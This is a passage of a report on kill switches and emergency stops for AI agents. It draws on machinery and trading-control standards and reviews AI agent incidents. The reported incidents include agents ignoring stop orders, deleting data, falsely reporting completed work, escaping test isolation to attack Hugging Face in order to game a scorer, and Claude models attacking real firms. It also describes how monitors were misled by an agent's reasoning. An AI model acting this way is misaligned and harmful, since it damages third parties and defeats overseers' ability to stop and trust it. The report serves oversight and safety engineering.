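| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | Yes | End the process and revoke its credentials immediately |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the power goes off | Yes | Finish marking the current order, then revoke the credentials |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | No | Pause the loop but leave the credentials valid |

The choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on a risk assessment. A heavy spindle may coast for a long time after losing power, so braking it under power before cutting the power can be safer. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, category 2 is only for changing the operating mode. A manual from the motor manufacturer JVL states that an emergency stop must override every other function in every mode.

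By this standard, many pauses in agent software would not count as emergency stops, because they leave the process and its credentials live. In Khan's experiments, actions still went through during such pauses. A category 2 stop is fine while a manager considers a refund, but it is a poor response to an agent that is making duplicate payments.

Machinery rules also restrict restarting. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850, a stop stays in force until someone resets it by hand where it was triggered. The reset permits a restart but must not cause one.

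### Failure on demand

A valve that has stuck open looks like a working one until somebody needs it to close. Engineers therefore estimate the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that a stop system won't act when an emergency comes. For one component, HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses this approximation:

average probability of failure = rate of undetected dangerous failures × test interval ÷ 2

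The division by two is there because a fault can begin at any point between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. Suppose a component has one such failure per million hours. With a test every year (8,760 hours), the result is:

0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0044, or 1 in 228

With a test every five years, it is:

0.000001 × 43,800 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.022, or 1 in 46

Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that the probability of failure on demand is also the average share of time for which the protection is down. Nobody knows when these outages happen, but they average about 38 hours a year for the component tested yearly and about eight days a year for the one tested every five years.

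The failure probabilities of the sensor, logic solver and valve add up, so testing one part often can't make up for neglecting another. Frequent partial tests of a single part can't replace full tests either. HSE gives the example of a valve that has 0.016 dangerous failures a year, in a plant that shuts down for a full test every four years. The valve's probability of failure is 0.032. Moving it part of the way every three months finds some faults early and cuts the probability to 0.015. Even an hourly partial test would only cut it to 0.014, because some faults, such as a valve that doesn't quite close, show up only in the full test.

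Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call it "overly optimistic" for many applications to assume that even a full test reveals every hidden fault, because deliberately upsetting a live process may be impractical or dangerous.

A company that drills its kill switch can make the same mistake as a plant that tests its valves by moving them only slightly. If the monthly drill ends the refund agent's process but never tries to block a payment in the bank's queue, running the drill more often will barely improve the chance of a complete stop. HSE's rule of thumb is that tests should be much more frequent than emergencies, because otherwise a fault is likely to go unnoticed until a real emergency.

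### Why the formula does not fit software

The formula assumes that components fail at random and at a steady rate. Software doesn't wear out. Its faults are systematic, meaning they exist from the day someone writes or installs the code and cause a failure whenever the right conditions arise. A kill switch that overlooks sub-agents on other machines will fail every time such sub-agents exist, and only then, so it has no hourly failure rate to put into the formula.

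Repeating an identical drill on unchanged software shows little that the first drill didn't, but a drill under new conditions may reveal a fault that has been there all along. A backup copy of a program is also less useful than a backup valve, because the copy contains the same mistakes as the original, while two valves will usually stick at different times.

The formula still applies to physical parts, such as a relay that cuts a server's power. For the software, the timing of drills should depend more on changes to the system than on the calendar. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the European Union's securities regulator, takes this approach, listing new kill-switch logic among the changes after which a firm should consider testing again.

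### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a systematic fault cost Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, more than $460 million. The fault had been present for years but was active for about 45 minutes, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

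Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function. In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

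When the market opened, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which no longer had a working check for when to stop. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold a net $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

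Knight had warnings before the market opened. From about 8 a.m., its system sent staff 97 automatic emails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled". The firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior employees saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. But nothing connected that limit to the router, and the monitoring screen showed no limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies of one trading group, but not for the router.

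Knight seems to have spent most of the 45 minutes working out what to do, since people noticed the problem early. It had no procedure for when its technology staff should disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. That reactivated Power Peg on those servers too, and they began to fail as the eighth had.

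Another part of Knight's system had recognised that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. The doubled refunds also occur because the component that issues them lacks information held elsewhere in the company. The SEC suggests a control that compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control could have caught the error even if nobody knew what Power Peg was.

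### A check on each order and a stop for all of them

The main American rule on such controls, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), was already in force. It requires brokers with direct access to a market to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an abnormal price or size, or appear to be duplicates, but it doesn't mention a kill switch. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule.

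The rule puts these controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explain that a broker may use another company's software only if that company is independent of the customer whose orders the software checks. The broker must also review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight had reviewed its controls, but in those reviews it never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

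Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, on any or all markets. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without that record, it could only cancel everything. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) says that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders or any subset, though the firm doesn't need one button for all its systems.

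Other articles of the regulation require controls on orders before firms send them. Firms must cap each order's price, value and volume, and the number of messages they send. They must have a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee re-enables the strategy. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them. Firms must test once a year that these controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the heaviest load of the previous six months.

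Trading therefore already has counterparts to a compliance twin and a kill switch, and it needs both. The kill function alone would have done little for Knight, because it cancels only orders that have not yet traded, and the router would have kept sending new ones. Article 14 separately requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market and to manage the positions it leaves.

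### How the pairing worked at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London firm meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the figure into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes a pop-up that listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings that could be overridden, known as soft blocks. Hard blocks, which a trader can't override, stopped $248 billion. Later controls blocked or suspended about another $170 billion, and the trading algorithm was releasing the rest gradually. The trader cancelled the order 14 minutes after entering it. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3% of the order, and it lost $48 million.

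The automatic limits did much better than the people monitoring trades. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, one team didn't react to 284 alerts, and another team's software had filtered out most of the alerts it should have seen. The trader who had made the mistake was the one who found it. The London desk also had no hard limit on the total value of an order, although the equivalent desk in New York did. Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time but had never tested an order passing through all of them, which left a gap similar to that of a partial valve test.

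Regulators publish detailed accounts of failures but rarely of stops that worked, so these two cases can't show how reliable trading controls are overall. Surveys of firms are more reassuring. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms it examined, though some had weak testing or hadn't made clear who was responsible for the controls. ESMA's briefing reports that most European firms have such controls, but their practices often differ and are "not always robust".

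### What carries over to AI agents

Limits that a system checks before acting carry over most directly to AI agents. Suppose the refund desk rarely pays more than 40 refunds an hour, and the shop adds a throttle that disables payments after 100. An agent paying one refund a second would reach that limit in under two minutes, whereas the employee on call needed five minutes just to decide. The throttle also works when the payment records are late, because it only has to count the agent's own payments.

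Such limits work well in trading because an order is little more than a stock, a direction, a price and a quantity, and a firm can put numerical bounds on most of that. An agent that writes emails or runs code can do harm in far more ways. No numerical limit can distinguish a harmless email from one that gives away a client's plans, so the check needs a world state like Sentinel's, which brings its own errors.

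A safe state is also harder to find for an AI agent. A press is usually safe once it stops moving, but the trading firm Knight still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions after its orders stopped. An agent may use a dozen tools, each of which leaves something different unfinished when stopped, and its operator has to work out a safe state for all of them.

The biggest difference is that an industrial machine, unlike an AI agent, can't reason about its stop switch. The 1-in-228 figure is valid only if the emergency and the failure of the stop are unrelated. With a model that resists shutdown, the emergency could itself cause the stop to fail, and drills with a well-behaved agent would not reveal this. Physical separation between the agent and the switch therefore matters even more than in a chemical plant.

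Trading firms already apply controls to people who can reason about them, their human traders. ESMA's briefing says that traders should not be able to get past a hard block by changing its settings or splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. It also says that a firm must be able to suspend an outside supplier's algorithm without the supplier's consent. Both rules would suit AI agents well. But the risk of being fired or prosecuted deters many traders from evading a limit. An agent's operator can't count on that deterrent and has to rely on the block itself.

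## Incidents and surveys from deployed AI agents

Reports of incidents with AI agents usually record who noticed the problem, how long the agent kept going and what stopped it. Users of Replit and OpenClaw had problems during their own work. The larger incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests for which the companies had deliberately switched off some of the models' safeguards. Those tests are a poor guide to how ordinary agents behave, but the people who had to stop the agents faced the same problem as any other operator.

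### Orders that the agent ignored

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, an online programming service. Lemkin reported that the agent deleted the application's live database even though he had told it to make no more changes. That instruction was the only safeguard against the deletion. Lemkin noticed only after the deletion was complete, when it was too late for a kill switch to stop it. A check before the action could have caught it with a simple rule that the agent may not delete anything from a live database. Replit later began to separate live databases from the ones its agent uses during development.

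OpenClaw is open-source software that connects a language model to a person's messages, files and other tools. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, saw her OpenClaw agent deleting her emails. According to a commentary for lawyers in the Open Legal Blog Archive, she typed "Do not do that" and then "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept deleting them. It had deleted hundreds by the time she reached her desktop computer and ended the process.

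Yue noticed the problem and decided to act while the agent was still working, so much of the delay came from having to reach a control that worked. Being able to end the process remotely would have saved some of the emails. The agent also ignored a confirmation step she had set up, which it could do only because the step relied on the agent to follow it. An enforcement point would have held each deletion until Yue approved it, and even a crude limit on deletions per hour would have reduced the damage.

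An agent's report that it has stopped is also weak evidence. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues had twenty researchers try to break OpenClaw agents over two weeks that same month. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the system's records showed otherwise. One agent was pressed to delete a confidential email but had no tool for doing so. It disabled its own email program instead and announced that the reset was complete. Shapira and colleagues looked for possible failures and did not measure how common they are. They also gave the agents wider access than OpenClaw's security advice recommends.

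### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to work separately. OpenAI had left out the safeguards that its public products use to block hacking, because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

The agents got past these restrictions, reached the internet and compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer. The three investigators, two from METR and one from the research organisation Redwood Research, worked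 at OpenAI for six days and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows how many chances it had to stop the agents.

| Date in 2026 | Warning or event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handle the July incident do not learn how serious this is |
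| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about network activity | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | An internal service the agents have taken over fails | Staff take it offline, revoke credentials and rebuild it |
| 7 July | Security tests resume | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detects and contains the intrusion |
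| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A security tool raises an alert about unusual use of internal accounts | At 17:37, staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion | It blocks ExploitGym from running at all |

Staff probably had their best chance to prevent the attack on 27 June, when they had traced an alert to the right test and could have stopped the run, but judged this unnecessary. Knight Capital also had warnings that nobody treated as a reason to stop. OpenAI's July repair removed one fault but did not deal with the agents' communication, and the tests resumed within two days. A rule against restarting a test until someone had explained what the agents were doing might have kept the tests off for longer.

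Staff began stopping the runs more than five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and created a new administrator account. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in its own systems over two and a half days, or about one every 12 seconds. At that average rate, a delay of five and a half hours would allow about 1,600 more actions.

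OpenAI did not end the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs were over by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators they had identified. Activity then fell sharply, partly because the attack had produced little that would help fool the scorer. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security signals, then revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend cover had been a weakness.

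Halting the main model behind the attack took longer than halting the test. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that all work using that family of models was shut down, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July staff found and shut down another saved version, which they had overlooked for six days and which was still handling a little traffic.

### Whether a check would have caught it

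*The kill switch that never got pressed* (Olivier, 2026), published the day after OpenAI disclosed the incident, argued that OpenAI lacked a check outside the model on every network call, use of credentials and tool call. Olivier accepted that such a check would not have found the software flaw the agents used, but thought it would have limited what they could do afterwards. His company, Cerbos, sells such checks.

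OpenAI's account supports part of this argument. Its network controls blocked at least one attempt to reach the internet, and the agents then found a route those controls did not cover. A check on each action would therefore have helped only if it also covered that route. This is Anderson's condition that a monitor must always be invoked.

OpenAI also ran its "auto-review" system on some of the recorded runs. In this system, a second model reviews tool calls that need special permissions before they take effect. OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The result is encouraging but preliminary, because the runs were already finished and OpenAI chose them knowing how they ended.

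In tests after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task also fell by as much as a factor of 100 when OpenAI used the instructions and surrounding software from its public products. But if the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have taken part. That estimate is rough, because the agents influenced one another and a smaller group might never have formed. Still, it shows why a large improvement in behaviour is not enough when a company runs thousands of agents at once.

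### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since made pausing the default response to serious security alerts. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitoring system in which simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and tool calls. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

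On 27 June, by contrast, staff would stop the run only if they concluded from an alert that stopping was necessary. The activity they found was real, so the new rule would have required them to pause the run, provided that the system had given the alert its highest priority.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity surfacing in its monitoring, and responders then have another 30 minutes from when the page arrives. The total delay could therefore reach an hour, enough time for about 290 actions at the average rate Hugging Face recorded. The test may also keep running if nobody answers the page. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company is still working on software to end a test when responders don't react quickly. Axios reported that OpenAI's goal is fully autonomous shutdown, which would remove this dependence on staff in severe cases.

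The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the more capable Astra models, it covers all tool use. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches. Evaluating a written rule takes much less computing, but the monitoring is meant to detect behaviour that no written rule covers.

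Monitors of this type existed before the incident, but they were not running on the tests involved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim comes from replaying a known incident, and OpenAI had also used hindsight to improve its techniques for finding this kind of behaviour in old records, so the next incident may be harder to detect. In October 2026 METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of internal agents as of 21 July.

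The 30-minute rule applies to OpenAI's own research, not to a shop that runs an agent on one of its models. According to OpenAI's help pages, the company may pause or end a customer's chat as a precaution, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own servers. According to the developer guide, the alert contains an identifier but not the details, so the customer's software has to retrieve them and match them to the affected work. A shop that wants such an alert to pause its refund agent must therefore build that connection itself in advance.

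### Four tests with a live connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth. In all four cases, an outside partner had built the test environment. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

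| Model | What it did | Did it stop itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside organisations' systems | It tried to abort the task but could not |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems ran | No |
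| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Yes, after concluding that the target was real |

Each of the seven runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and no operator stopped any of them in response to the attacks. Mythos 5 published a package to a public software registry, whose own security system removed it after about an hour. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. The first search missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which dated from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR.

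When Anthropic restarted the internal research model from points within the same run, it continued the attack in most cases. Its original decision to stop may therefore have been luck, which makes it weak evidence for relying on an agent's judgement. Mythos 5 convinced itself that its surroundings were simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real, and in later experiments it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

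The same reasoning also caused new monitors that Anthropic tested to miss the Mythos 5 incident. The monitors read a model's reasoning after a run, and they relied on Mythos 5's reasoning that no real harm was occurring. They caught the other incidents. Classifiers that Anthropic uses in its public products did better. The cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents in the first disclosure, and a separate classifier for autonomous actions would have blocked two of them. A monitor can use an agent's reasoning to find warning signs, but it should not treat that reasoning as evidence about the outside world.

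A compliance twin might not have done better, because it could have recorded the test environment as offline and so repeated the error in the instructions. A list of permitted targets would have been more reliable, because an enforcement point could refuse every other address whether or not the internet was reachable. But nobody had written such a list, and the instructions did not say which systems were in scope, so even a careful checker would have had no clear rule to enforce.

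Even with correct isolation, that list would sometimes still be needed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The institute had deliberately given it internet access.

The Opus 4.6 case also shows the value of giving agents a way to give up, since the model attacked outside systems after failing to abort its task. At OpenAI, 93% of the ExploitGym tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages were among the 198, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. OpenAI now trains models to report a broken task or stop safely. This might make an emergency less likely, although it isn't a kill switch.

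### Stops that nobody publishes

The operator's own automatic kill switch did not end the harm in any of these incidents. This doesn't show that such switches usually fail, because incidents that are stopped quickly are less likely to be made public. A company has little reason to announce that it halted a faulty refund agent after two minutes, but it may have to disclose that its agent broke into another business.

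OpenAI described a rare exception in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The company had paused access to an internal model built for long tasks after limited use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. It then used those failures to design new tests. The case shows that a company will sometimes withdraw a useful model on its own initiative, but it provides no evidence about halting an agent in the middle of harmful work.

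Some incidents also stay unpublished because nobody has found them. Anthropic found its cases only through a deliberate search, one of them about seven months after it happened. Unusually, it also reported how many runs it had reviewed. The first review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access and found six in which it attacked real systems, or about one in 23,500. Many of those runs may have had no access, so the rate among runs that did could be much higher. A later, automated search of about 481 million records found no further cases of similar severity.

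Even that rate is little help in predicting how an agent would handle refunds, because these models were instructed to attack a target and the usual safeguards were off. Nobody has published how many runs by agents in ordinary business use are uneventful, so no one can calculate a failure rate from the known incidents.

### What companies report about themselves

Surveys could fill part of this gap, but the available figures are about preparation in general. *Is your business prepared to shut down an AI agent*, by the IT services company Acora, cites the 2026 AI Impact Survey by the accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton. The survey found that about one in five businesses had tested their plans for responding to AI incidents, while nearly three in four were at least piloting AI systems with direct access to sensitive data and critical processes. Acora does not give the sample size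 or the question wording, and it sells help with AI governance.

An "AI incident" could be a wrong answer from a chatbot or a leak of personal data, so a company might have tested its plan without ever halting an agent. Testing can also mean a tabletop discussion, which Acora recommends. Such a discussion can reveal that two managers each expect the other to give the stop order, but it can't show whether a queued payment will still go out. Presumably fewer than one in five companies have rehearsed a complete stop.

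Acora also cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of businesses planned to use agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature model for governing them. It ends by warning readers not to join "the 79% who are still unsure" whether they could shut down an agent. If that number is simply the remainder of Deloitte's 21%, it is the share of businesses without a mature governance model, not the share unsure about shutdown. A company can have a working off switch without mature governance, and even excellent policies don't guarantee that a switch will stop every sub-agent.

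Respondents may also overrate themselves. Before 19 July, OpenAI could reasonably have told a surveyor that it had security monitoring, on-call staff and the ability to stop a test. It did have all three, but its agents still reached Hugging Face. Surveyors would learn more by asking companies when they last stopped an agent, how long it took and who confirmed that nothing was still running.

The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, records what the developers of 30 prominent agents document publicly, rather than relying on self-ratings. Some agents that act on their own had no documented way to stop them, and some business platforms documented only a way to stop every agent at once. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for four of the 13 most autonomous agents. Undocumented controls may exist, but a customer who cannot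 find out how to stop an agent cannot practise doing so, and should get an answer from the developer before giving the agent access to payments.
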